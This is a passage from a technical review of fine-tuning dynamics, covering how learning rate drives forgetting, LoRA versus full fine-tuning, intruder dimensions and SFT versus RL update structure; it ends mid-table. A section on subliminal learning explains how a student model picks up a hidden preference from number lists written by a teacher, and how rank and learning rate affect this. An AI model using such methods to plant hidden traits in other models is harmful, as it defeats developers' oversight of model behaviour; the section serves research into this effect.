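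The model soon stopped writing deleted rules. Their share fell from one half to nearly zero, beginning with the lowest level of the tree. The similarity between synonyms stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude longer. Throughout that time, the model could still use deleted rules in its input to predict the next token almost as well as is theoretically possible.

Luo and colleagues then compared learning rates (η) of 3×10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 3×10⁻⁴. Adam keeps each step at roughly η whatever the size of the gradient, so they expected steady changes to depend on ηt and accumulated noise on η²t. The curves for writing deleted rules coincided when plotted against ηt but not η²t, while the curves for the representations coincided against η²t but not ηt. Raising the rate from the lowest to the highest therefore made the behaviour change about 10 times sooner and the representations decay about 100 times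 sooner. Late in training, the weights' distance from their original values grew roughly as √t and also followed η²t.

The continued push against deleted rules might by itself have made the representations decay. To test this, the researchers dropped any wrong token from the loss once its score was far enough below the top score. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed along the same curve as before, which is good evidence that noise caused the decay.

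### Weight decay and a pull toward the original weights

Two further settings changed how long the representations lasted, but neither affected how quickly the model stopped writing deleted rules. One moved each weight a fraction ηλ of the way back to its original value at every step, where λ sets the strength of the pull. This limited the random drift, and a strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run. Suppressing the deleted rules evidently required only small changes to the weights.

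The other was weight decay, a common setting that moves each weight a fraction ηλ of the way toward zero at each step. It takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to have a large effect. When weight decay was strong enough to destroy the old representations before noise did, the model lost them after about 1/(ηλ) steps, so the time to lose them also scales with 1/η. This hardly matters in short runs. With η = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.01, for example, 1/(ηλ) is ten million steps.

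### From the grammar to natural language

Luo and colleagues also trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, and then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French. They also compared its internal vectors for French sentences with those for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two sets of vectors became more alike after about step 100, a sign that the model was losing information about French sentence structure.

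When retrained on both languages, a model taken from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. Models taken from step 1,000 or later needed nearly as much retraining as one that had only ever seen English. Runs with English and Turkish gave similar results. The bilingual runs used only one fine-tuning learning rate, so they support the order of events but don't test the η²t scaling.

The grammar experiment shows that noise alone can destroy an unused ability long after the behaviour has changed. A small model trained on an artificial language suits this test because the researchers know every rule and can track it. The results don't show how many steps the process would take in a large model, or whether noise is the main cause of forgetting there. Deleted rules never appear in the fine-tuning data, so the average gradient should do little to preserve or damage them. But training on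 chat or code uses many of the same internal features as a model's other abilities, so the average gradient could damage those features, and that damage would be proportional to ηt.

The grammar runs also lasted up to ten million steps at a constant learning rate, far longer than ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use only one style of indentation or string formatting, they saw a similar separation only "in limited cases".

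### Forgetting at the same loss

In larger models, forgetting often starts too early for slow noise to be the obvious explanation. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) offer another explanation, based on curvature, in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on replies from Anthropic's HH dialogue data set, at several learning rates, and compared checkpoints with the same training loss. The models trained at higher rates did worse on six general multiple-choice tests, and their internal vectors had rotated further from the original model's.

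To see why, Rofin and colleagues looked at points along each of the first 100 updates. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to the size of the step, but the improvement in the loss grew more slowly. For example, if a step of size 1 lowers the loss by 0.9 and a step of size 2 lowers it by 1.6, the larger step causes about twice the rotation for less than twice the improvement. If this happens at every step, a high-rate run goes through more rotation than a low-rate run to reach the same loss.

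By this account, what counts as a high rate depends on the model's sharpness, the curvature of its loss in the steepest direction. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding a little random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, sharpness stayed steady while the pretraining learning rate was constant and rose when the developers lowered the rate near the end. Models fine-tuned from those later checkpoints also forgot more. A fine-tuning rate that causes little forgetting in one base model may therefore cause much more in another.

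The causal link to pretraining is uncertain, though. When the researchers continued pretraining for 2,000 steps with and without lowering the learning rate, sharpness followed similar curves in both runs. They suspect the runs were too short or that a change of data affected the results.

### How much does a lower rate save?

Comparisons at equal numbers of training steps show the largest differences, but they are hard to interpret. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify satellite photographs. Xia then measured how much of its original accuracy on CIFAR-100, an unrelated set of everyday images, the model kept. With full fine-tuning, retention fell from 55.0% at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶ to 3.7% at 10⁻⁴.

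All these runs took about 300 steps, so the last had 33 times the ηt of the first and may simply have gone further along the same path. The effect also depended on the task and method. After training on pet breeds with LoRA, which generally needs higher rates than full fine-tuning, the model kept at least 97.7% of its accuracy at every rate.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found that even runs that learned similar amounts could differ greatly in how much they forgot. They trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B on questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and checked it on five other tests.

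| Learning rate | Batch size | Change on MMLU | Average change on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10⁻⁵ | 128 | +9.3 points | −33.0 points |
| 10⁻⁵ | 16 | +12.1 points | +0.55 points |

Both runs made two passes through the same data, but the low-rate run used smaller batches and so took eight times as many steps. Its ηt, which tracks steady movement, was 1.6 times that of the other run, while its η²t, which tracks accumulated noise, was only about a third as large. The low-rate run learned more and showed no measurable forgetting. This fits the scaling argument, but the comparison doesn't isolate the learning rate, because smaller batches also make each gradient noisier.

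Some of their other results fit a simple noise account less well. In the grammar experiment, the representations decayed as the weights moved further from their original values. Joshi and colleagues compared runs that forgot catastrophically with runs that did not, and found no noticeable difference in training loss or in several measures of how far the weights had moved. The direction in which the weights move probably matters more than how far they move.

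At the highest learning rate, Qwen2.5-7B lost about 20 to 49 points on tests that required written answers but only 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests. Much of the knowledge may have survived while the model became worse at expressing it, as in the early stage of the grammar experiment. This is a guess, because the two groups of tests also covered different skills.

### When a low rate learns too little

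A low learning rate can also leave the new task only partly learned. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about 200 invented authors. Qwen3-4B answered 65.8% of questions correctly when trained at the highest fixed rate that kept average forgetting below two points in validation, compared with 83.5% at the rate that was best for the new task. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 69.5% and 83.3%.

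Joshi and colleagues found the same trade-off on bar exam questions. Settings that limited forgetting to at most three points raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by only 7.3 points, while the best overall compromise raised it by 23.3 points but lost 9.9 points elsewhere.

Low rates may gain less partly because training stopped too soon. Prashant and colleagues trained for at most five passes at every rate. Joshi and colleagues added a third pass at low rates on a chemistry task and still didn't match the gains from higher rates, but a third pass raises ηt by only half, and the rates they tried differed by up to a factor of 20. Neither experiment shows what a low rate would achieve with the same ηt as a higher rate.

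*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, by Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), shows that results from a short training run can be misleading. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 worked solutions to maths problems. After one pass, the model had improved at maths but had gained little or got worse on some other tasks, and these other results looked worse still at a lower learning rate. Over eight passes, many of the other scores dipped and then recovered. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model finished at 63.3%, up from 44.1% before training. A low-rate run that stops after one pass may not have got through the dip.

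Training for longer at a high rate can also hurt performance. When Ren and colleagues doubled the rate to 10⁻⁴, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes through the data, performance eventually fell on most tasks, including maths.

Prashant and colleagues propose changing the rate during the run. They prove that for plain gradient descent, the forgetting caused by one small step is at most a constant times η√L, where L is the loss on the current batch. Their schedule, FINCH, keeps this product roughly constant by setting

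η = η_base / √L

with a smoothed value of L and an upper limit of 5×10⁻⁵. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, for example, the rate doubles, unless it reaches the limit. The largest steps therefore come after the model has learned much of the task.

With this schedule, Qwen3-4B reached 83.3% on the invented authors, and its average score on four general tests rose by 0.1 points. Ordinary fine-tuning had lowered that average by 9.6 points. Summed over two models and three tasks, the average losses fell from 61.9 points to 3.9.

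The theory behind the schedule is weaker than these results. The bound depends on √L because a high loss permits a large gradient, but the experiments used Adam, which removes most of the effect of gradient size. That is probably also why limiting gradient size helped so little in their tests. The researchers chose the ordinary runs only for their accuracy on the new task, so an intermediate fixed rate might have narrowed the gap. On the chemistry task, for instance, Joshi and colleagues reduced forgetting by 7.1 points and new learning by only 2.2 points by choosing different fixed settings.

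### Warm-up, decay and effective training time

Most runs change the learning rate on a fixed schedule. It rises from near zero during a warm-up and then falls, often along a cosine curve that ends at zero. For such a run, the sum of the rates over all steps replaces ηt, and the sum of their squares replaces η²t.

Warm-up means that early checkpoints have had less training than their step numbers suggest. If the rate rises evenly over 100 steps, the first ten steps add up to only about half of one step at the full rate. With cosine decay, many steps late in a run add little. Over a full run, cosine decay gives half the ηt of a constant rate at the peak value and three-eighths of the η²t.

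Xia's runs had a short warm-up followed by cosine decay, which put 28% of the total ηt into the first of six passes through the data. By the end of that pass, the weights in the median run had moved 40% of their final distance. This is between the 28% that purely steady movement would have covered and the roughly 59% for a pure random walk.

### Comparing runs fairly

Suppose we want to compare a 1,000-step run at a constant learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ with a run at 10⁻⁵. The right length for the run at the lower rate depends on what we want to hold equal between the two.

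| Held equal | Steps at 10⁻⁵ | Remaining difference in the slower run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 | one-fifth of the steady movement |
| ηt | 5,000 | one-fifth of the noise variance |
| η²t | 25,000 | five times the steady movement |
| Training loss | found by measurement | possibly a different route to the same loss |

Comparing runs at equal steps shows what each learning rate does with a fixed computing budget. It can't show that a low rate preserves old abilities better, because the slower run may just have learned less. Comparing at equal loss is better for that purpose, but only until the loss levels off. In the grammar experiment, the representations decayed long after the model had adapted to the new data, and the runs matched only when compared at equal η²t, the squared learning rate times training time.

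Whether runs are compared at equal steps or at equal ηt also affects conclusions about the shape of the weight update. In the toy model, runs at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 both have a stable rank of about 11 at step 1,000, because halving the rate has so far only halved the whole update. At equal ηt, just as each run finishes learning, their stable ranks are 11 and 6, so doubling the learning rate appears to nearly double the rank.

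## What low-rank adapters (LoRA) show

LoRA forces every weight update to have a low rank, and it often works nearly as well as full fine-tuning. This shows that a low-rank update is enough for many tasks, but not that training would find one without that constraint.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that low-rank adapters could nearly match full fine-tuning on a task, even though full fine-tuning itself produced high-rank updates. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning reached 87.5% accuracy, a rank-8 adapter 87.0% and a rank-1 adapter 86.8%. The updates from full fine-tuning consistently had an effective rank above 400, computed from plain singular values.

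### From intrinsic dimension to LoRA

The idea that fine-tuning needs few trainable parameters is older than LoRA. In 2018, Li and colleagues introduced intrinsic dimension, roughly the smallest number of trainable parameters with which training still works well. As Shuttleworth and colleagues recount, Aghajanyan and colleagues applied this measure to language models in 2021 and found that training a small number of parameters could reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. This led Hu and colleagues to propose that the weight change from fine-tuning has a low rank.

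That step was a hypothesis, because the number of parameters in an update doesn't determine its rank. If training adjusts a single number that multiplies a fixed random matrix, the update has one parameter and full rank, while a rank-1 update of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 8,000 parameters.

### When an adapter is enough

For *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the best-known study of when LoRA suffices, Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass through instruction and reasoning data. It used ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. The loss fell along nearly the same curve under full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA. Low-rank adapters followed this curve at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. After that, their loss kept falling, but more slowly.

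LoRA matched full fine-tuning only if the adapter had enough capacity for the data and covered all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones. An adapter of rank 256 on the attention matrices alone did worse than one of rank 128 on the feed-forward matrices, although both had about 250 million parameters. In some settings, large batches also hurt LoRA more than they hurt full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help.

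More recently, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found that LoRA did slightly worse than full fine-tuning across nine models trained on data from four commercial customers. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but the median adapter still achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's reduction in loss.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured capacity directly by training adapters on random tokens. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. A token chosen at random from 2,048 carries 11 bits, so a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704 bits. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. With about the same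 number of parameters, feed-forward adapters stored 1.5 times as much as attention adapters.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an adapter on a larger model can store. Thinking Machines Lab counts about 3 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, which could hold about 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. A language model needs about one bit per token to encode ordinary text, so the adapter could memorise about 6 million tokens. Learning general patterns from them should take less capacity.

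Reinforcement learning needs even less adapter capacity if the reward for each answer provides about one bit of information. The company's maths training run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which comes to about 320,000 bits by that estimate, and a rank-1 adapter did as well as full fine-tuning.

However, adapters take many training steps to reach their capacity. Tan and colleagues found that adapters stored 14 to 34% fewer bits after 16,000 steps than after 256,000. A short run can therefore store much less than an adapter can hold, and a low-rank adapter that matches full fine-tuning for 500 steps may still fall behind later.

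### Why LoRA's best learning rate is higher

In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit to 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a ratio of 9.8.

Part of the reason is probably that LoRA has fewer weights to move. In full fine-tuning of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, Adam can move all 4,096 weights that feed a given output by about the learning rate η in the helpful direction, for a combined effect of about 4,096η. In LoRA, B starts at zero, so changes to A have no effect at first, and only r entries of B feed the output. Each moves by about η, and after scaling by α/r their combined effect is about αη, if A's outputs are about as large as its inputs. With α = 32, LoRA would need a learning rate 4,096/32 = 128 times higher for the same initial effect.

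Thinking Machines Lab used a different argument and got a ratio of 64, half as large. Both estimates are far above the measured value, and the company writes that it has no adequate theory for the ratio. The first-step estimate leaves out the changes to A, which begin to matter as B grows, so the effective learning rate rises during the run. This fits the company's preliminary finding that the best ratio is closer to 15 in runs of less than about 100 steps.

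O'Neill and colleagues found a larger ratio of about 33. LoRA did best at a learning rate of 10⁻³ for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, while full fine-tuning did best near 3×10⁻⁵. But their runs lasted only about 80 to 625 steps, and the learning rates they tried were roughly a factor of three apart, so their result doesn't clearly conflict with a ratio of 10 or 15.

### When the best rate depends on rank

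Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out how the best learning rate should change with rank. Once A and B are both moving, each of the r directions contributes a change in B times a change in A, and each of these changes is proportional to η. Including the factor α/r, the total is proportional to

(α/r) × r × η² = αη²

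To keep the total the same, η must be proportional to 1/√α. The rank matters only if the trainer changes α along with it.

| Choice of α | Factor α/r | Best η | From rank 1 to rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | proportional to 1/r | independent of r | no change |
| proportional to √r | proportional to 1/√r | proportional to r^(−1/4) | 4 times lower |
| proportional to r | constant | proportional to r^(−1/2) | 16 times lower |

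Chen and colleagues tested the first and last of these rules on language models, image models and reinforcement learning. The best learning rates broadly followed the rules, though neighbouring ranks sometimes had the same best rate. The theory assumes wide matrices, high ranks and steps that use only the sign of the gradient, so it predicts trends better than exact values. It also fits the results of Thinking Machines Lab, which used α = 32 throughout and found that the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

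When A starts at zero and B at random values, A changes first instead of B. Each row of A has 4,096 weights that multiply the input, the same number that feed one output in full fine-tuning. With α/r = 1, the best learning rate no longer depends on rank, and in most of the models it was close to the best rate for full fine-tuning. A trainer could therefore search for the rate with an adapter, which takes less compute, and then use that rate in a full fine-tuning run.

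### How to find an intruder dimension

A LoRA update often leaves a mark on the weights that full fine-tuning usually doesn't. Shuttleworth and colleagues named it an intruder dimension, a strong singular direction of the fine-tuned weights that resembles none of the original ones. They look for it in each weight matrix as follows:

1. Split the original matrix W₀ and the fine-tuned matrix W₀ + ΔW into singular directions.
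2. Take the ten strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix.
3. Compute the cosine of each one with every output direction of the original matrix, and keep the largest.
4. Count the direction as an intruder if this largest cosine is below a cutoff, such as 0.5.

This method compares whole matrices, so it detects an update only if the update is strong enough relative to the original weights. The original directions together span the whole space, so an intruder is a mixture of them, but it combines so many that it isn't similar to any one. For example, an even mixture of 4,096 directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

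*VeFA* (2025) objects that fine-tuning can reorder the singular directions without causing any forgetting, and it defines intruders by comparison with a whole subspace. Step 3 already handles simple reordering because it checks every original direction. Near-ties in strength are a more serious problem. If five original directions have almost equal strength, a tiny update can replace one of them with an even mixture of all five. The mixture's cosine with each original direction is 0.45, so it counts as an intruder at a cutoff of 0.5.

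### Learning rate, training length and rank

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa with rank-8 adapters at several learning rates. Higher rates produced more intruders, although the models ended with similar accuracy. During training, an intruder's singular value rose gradually, moving the intruder up the ranking, and its direction kept changing. Training on more data produced more intruders at rank 8, up to a point, but made little difference at rank 1.

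The effect of rank is harder to isolate because the learning rate changed with it. In the main RoBERTa experiments, adapters up to rank 16 had intruders, while those at rank 64 had few or none. The researchers set α to 2r and held α × η constant, so the learning rate fell 64-fold, from 1.2×10⁻³ at rank 1 to 1.9×10⁻⁵ at rank 64. By Chen and colleagues' rule, the best rate should have fallen only 8-fold.

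In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found the opposite trend in Mistral-7B, with α = 2r and a standard learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴. The share of weight matrices with an intruder rose from 49% at rank 8 to 91% at rank 256. The falling learning rate therefore probably caused at least part of the drop with rank in RoBERTa. Very high ranks may still behave more like full fine-tuning, since a rank-2,048 adapter for Llama-2-7B had no intruders.

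### Do intruders cause forgetting?

In the RoBERTa runs, the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97. High learning rates could cause both, so Shuttleworth and colleagues also changed the intruders directly. In each matrix that had one, they took the strongest intruder, with singular value σ and directions u and v, and multiplied its strength by λ:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

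Setting λ to 1 leaves the intruder unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes it. For a rank-256 adapter trained on maths with Llama-2-7B, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.1%. In a control test on RoBERTa, weakening an original direction of similar strength increased forgetting.

This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting, but they aren't always dispensable. In a rank-16 adapter trained on the same maths data, setting λ = 0.3 cut task accuracy by 15%. Intruders also don't explain forgetting in general. Full fine-tuning had almost none among its strongest directions, yet it forgot more than LoRA in the main comparisons. LoRA forgot more at high learning rates and when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, each of which added its own intruders.

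### A critical strength for each layer

In the toy model of signal and noise, a signal stood out in the singular values only above a certain strength. Xie and Alanwar apply the same mathematics to LoRA, with the original weights in the place of the noise. They treat the strongest direction of the update as if it pointed in a random direction and calculate how strong it must be to rise above the singular values of W₀. For a square matrix with p singular values σᵢ, the critical strength is

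θ\* = 1/φ, where φ = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

and z is slightly larger than the strongest singular value. If the strongest is 1 and nearly all the others are close to 0, θ\* is about 1. If half of the others are 0.9 instead, θ\* falls to about 0.32. A matrix with many directions nearly as strong as its strongest is therefore easier to disrupt. The calculation needs only the original weights, so it can be done before training.

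To test the formula, Xie and Alanwar took 18 trained adapters for seven models, scaled each one up and down, and recorded the scale at which an intruder first appeared in each matrix. Across 9,840 of these layer scans, the formula's prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value 82% of the time. This was no more accurate than a simple baseline that gives every layer its adapter's median measured value, which was within a factor of two 83% of the time. However, the baseline requires the measurements first and can't distinguish one layer from another.

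At their actual strength, fourteen of the adapters had both layers with intruders and layers without. In these adapters, the formula had a mean AUC of 0.89, meaning that 89% of the time, on average, it gave a randomly chosen layer with an intruder a higher risk than a randomly chosen layer without one. A simpler rule, which uses the strongest original singular value as the threshold, ordered the layers slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.66 for the formula.

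The same training recipe had very different effects on different models. At rank 256, intruders appeared in 91% of the matrices in Mistral-7B, 8 to 17% in the Qwen and Llama models, and none in OLMo-2-7B. Halving the learning rate for Mistral cut its share to 27% and did not reduce its accuracy on maths problems. It also limited the damage to the model's predictions on Wikipedia text, where perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) rose by 1.12 instead of 4.71. The lower rate made little difference on Qwen2.5-7B, which was already below the threshold in most layers.

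To separate the effect of the threshold from that of update size, Xie and Alanwar strengthened the adapter either only in layers above their thresholds or only in layers below them, keeping the total update size the same. In Mistral, strengthening the layers above their thresholds raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while strengthening those below raised it to 39. For Qwen and Llama, the damage differed only by a factor of about 1.5, so factors other than the threshold matter a lot in those models. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard's *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (2026) analyzes a simplified mathematical model of attention that also has a critical update size, beyond which its representations change sharply.

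Full fine-tuning stays below the threshold largely because it spreads its update over many directions. In Xie and Alanwar's full runs, the participation ratio was about 385 for Qwen2.5-7B and 345 for Llama-3.1-8B. Outside the main original directions, the strongest part of the update had a median of 0.5% of the critical strength for Qwen and 0.8% for Llama. An update spread evenly over 385 directions is √385, or about 20, times weaker in each direction than one with the same energy in a single direction. That accounts for much of the gap. The rest may come from smaller updates or from changes along the main original directions, which don't create intruders. A high enough learning rate could presumably push full fine-tuning over the threshold too.

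### A false pattern in subliminal learning

Research on subliminal learning shows how easily an effect of learning rate can be mistaken for an effect of rank. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a hidden preference from data that seems unrelated to that preference. For example, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" copy of the original model on the lists, and the student starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

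Nief and colleagues (2026) reported that this effect followed an inverted U, weak at very low ranks, strongest at middle ranks and weak again at high ranks. They concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reproduced the inverted U by training every rank at the same learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the inverted U disappeared. The preference was then strongest at the lowest ranks and weakened steadily as the rank rose.

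The scaling rule predicts this result. Feng and colleagues set α = r, so the best rate should be 16 times lower at rank 256 than at rank 1. At a shared rate, the lowest-rank students had barely changed. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) similarly argues that the many proposed LoRA variants need separately tuned rates for a fair comparison.

With tuned learning rates, low ranks had a large advantage on small data sets. After training on 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 lists, students at every tested rank acquired the preference strongly, as did fully fine-tuned students. Subliminal learning therefore also occurs without LoRA, but a LoRA student can acquire the preference from much less data.

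The corrected pattern also has limits. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference. When they instead chose the rate with the lowest loss on held-out data, as a developer normally would, the decline with rank remained for cats and dolphins, but students hardly acquired a preference for owls or dogs at any rank. For a more complex trait, answering in French whenever a question contained a woman's name, ranks 3 to 8 worked better than rank 1.

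### From a LoRA run to a full fine-tune

A LoRA run and a full run start from the same gradient G₀. Under plain gradient descent, the first full update is −ηG₀, while the first LoRA update, as Shuttleworth and colleagues derive, is

ΔW = −η(α/r)² G₀AᵀA

The factor AᵀA keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in r random input directions. If G₀ has one dominant direction, LoRA matches its output side exactly, but the input side has a cosine of only about √(r/n) with the true one, or 0.06 for r = 16 and n = 4,096. An early LoRA update should therefore predict how a full run will change a layer's output much better than it predicts which inputs will trigger the change. Adam makes this relation less exact because it rescales each entry.

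LoRA is also a fair guide to how the loss will fall in full fine-tuning, as long as the adapter covers all layers, has spare capacity and uses a well-tuned learning rate. It is a less certain guide to when other changes happen, because its effective learning rate rises as B grows.

A LoRA run can't show how the rank of a full update would grow, because the rank of a LoRA update can't exceed the adapter rank r. When Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping raised r in RoBERTa models, tuning the learning rate for each rank, the stable rank of the update grew much more slowly than r (*Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*).

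Side effects of LoRA are also a poor guide to those of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning may not produce the intruder dimensions seen in a LoRA run, and even without them it may cause more forgetting than LoRA does. A hidden preference that a model picks up from a small data set with LoRA may appear under full fine-tuning only with far more data.

Even so, the two kinds of update may be similar in some ways despite their different ranks. Feng and colleagues compared student models that had learned to prefer owls. A rank-2 student named the owl 98% of the time, and its update had a participation ratio of 1.6. A fully fine-tuned student, trained on four times as much data, named the owl 86% of the time, and its update had a participation ratio of 1,938. The eight strongest directions in each matrix of the full update held only 3% of its energy. With only those directions applied, the student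 named the owl 19% of the time, but when the researchers scaled them up to the size of the whole update, it did so 86% of the time. The full update therefore contained a low-rank version of the trait that was too weak to have much effect alone. The result comes from a single run of each kind, and similar behaviour doesn't establish that LoRA and full fine-tuning used the same directions.

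## How supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning differ over training

Within its rank limit, a LoRA update can spread its energy evenly across directions or concentrate it in one. Liu and colleagues found that, at a learning rate where both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) worked, the SFT updates became more evenly spread during training while the RL updates became more concentrated.

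### Effective rank by step and learning rate

Liu and colleagues trained four base models and their instruction-tuned versions, all Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. They trained on GSM8K and, in a second set of runs, on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Every adapter had rank 16, and the RL algorithm was GRPO. They computed each adapter's effective rank from its squared singular values and averaged the results. Effective rank can range from 1 to 16 here, and its noise baseline is close to 16 because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

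The table shows how the effective rank changed during training at each learning rate. The accuracies are for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and come from separate runs in the same paper.

| Learning rate | Effective rank in SFT | SFT accuracy | Effective rank in RL | RL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10⁻⁶ | falls | 32.4% | falls | 27.0% |
| 5×10⁻⁵ | rises after about step 25 | 43.0% | falls | 42.4% |
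| 5×10⁻⁴ | rises after about step 25 | 42.7% | falls | 0.2% |
| 5×10⁻³ | falls | 0.6% | falls | 0.0% |

The clearest comparison is at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, where the model learned from both methods. At 5×10⁻⁴ and above, RL destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems, so the falling rank there comes from a model that no longer works. The common view that changes start narrow and then spread fits SFT at useful learning rates, at least from step 25 onwards, but it doesn't fit RL at any learning rate.

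Liu and colleagues also measured how much the 16 directions turned. Their overlap score is 1 if the directions at two steps span the same space and 0 if the two spaces are perpendicular. They used step 5 as the reference and found that the output directions turned much faster in RL than in SFT at low learning rates, and that the gap narrowed at higher rates.

### From SFT to RL in four steps

SFT and GRPO differ in several ways, so Liu and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time:

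1. SFT trains on the reference answers in the data set.
2. Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains on answers that the model generated before training, and keeps only the correct ones.
3. The third setting uses the same stored answers but subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward.
4. GRPO generates new answers throughout training and adds its own safeguards, such as a limit on how strongly one update can favour an answer.

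Rejection sampling behaved like SFT, and the third setting behaved like GRPO, in both effective rank and how fast the directions turned. Subtracting the mean reward therefore accounts for most of the difference between SFT and GRPO. Training on the model's own answers, or generating them during the run, had little effect on these measures.

A small example shows what the subtraction does. Suppose that one of four answers to a problem is correct, and that the gradient for answer i is s + cᵢ, where s is common to all four answers and cᵢ is specific to one. Without the subtraction, only the correct answer counts, and the total is

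s + c₁

With the subtraction, the correct answer has a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25, so the total is

0.75(s + c₁) − 0.25(3s + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) = 0.75c₁ − 0.25(c₂ + c₃ + c₄)

The subtraction cancels what the answers have in common and leaves only the differences between them. It also gives wrong answers a negative weight, which trains the model away from them. The four-step comparison can't separate these two effects.

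### Why the subtraction might narrow the update

Liu and colleagues explain the result by the relative strength of steady learning and gradient noise. The effect of steady learning is proportional to the learning rate η and is concentrated in the directions that respond most strongly. The effect of noise is proportional to η² and is spread more evenly. Steady learning therefore dominates at a low rate and lowers the effective rank, while noise can dominate at a higher rate and raise it.

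Subtracting the mean removes much of what the answers share but keeps most of the contrasts. In their model, this weakens the spreading effect of noise more than the concentrating effect of learning, so the rank falls at both learning rates. The shared part also kept successive updates pointing in similar directions. Without it, each batch has more influence on the update's direction, which changes faster. The subtraction also removes some of the most efficient learning, so noise does relatively more harm, which favours a lower learning rate.

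The proof of these results is for a simple quadratic model trained by plain gradient descent on pairs of examples. It assumes that the two examples in each pair are alike along directions the model already uses and opposed along newly useful ones. It also covers only a limited range of learning rates, so it doesn't explain why the rank in SFT falls again at 5×10⁻³.

Two modified optimisers partly test this in practice. The SFT version evens out the singular values of each update to B, and it got the highest accuracy in all four settings tested. On Llama-3.2-3B, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 43.0% to 45.7%. But it also replaces Adam with plain gradient descent for B, so the gain doesn't come from the flatter spectrum alone. The RL version evens out only the part of the update outside B's current output directions. It did best in six of eight settings, though often by less than the spread between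 repeated runs.

### One direction per matrix

Even in full fine-tuning, a very small part of the update seems to account for most of the benefit of RL. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest singular direction of each weight update, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the original weights. Across a range of models and RL algorithms, the resulting models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests.

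The reported recovery of over 99% of the gains is a ratio of accuracies, which includes accuracy the original model already had. In one run on Qwen3-8B-Base, the checkpoint at 5% of training had 66% of the final model's score. For a run like that, a ratio of 99.17% would still mean recovering about 98% of the gain made after that checkpoint, so the correction makes little difference.

Most of the update lies outside its strongest direction. In a run with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, that direction had 19.3% of the update's size, or 3.7% of its energy (squared size). Altaf found a similar share of energy, 4.2%, in instruction updates, though in much smaller matrices. The strongest direction can replace the whole update because the researchers scaled it up about fivefold. Similarly, a few directions with 3% of the energy were enough to produce the owl preference in subliminal learning once they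 were scaled up.

Cai and colleagues repeated the test for other kinds of training, including distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model.

| Training | Average size of the update | Accuracy with one direction, relative to the full update |
|---|---|---|
| RL (DAPO) | 0.01 | 100% |
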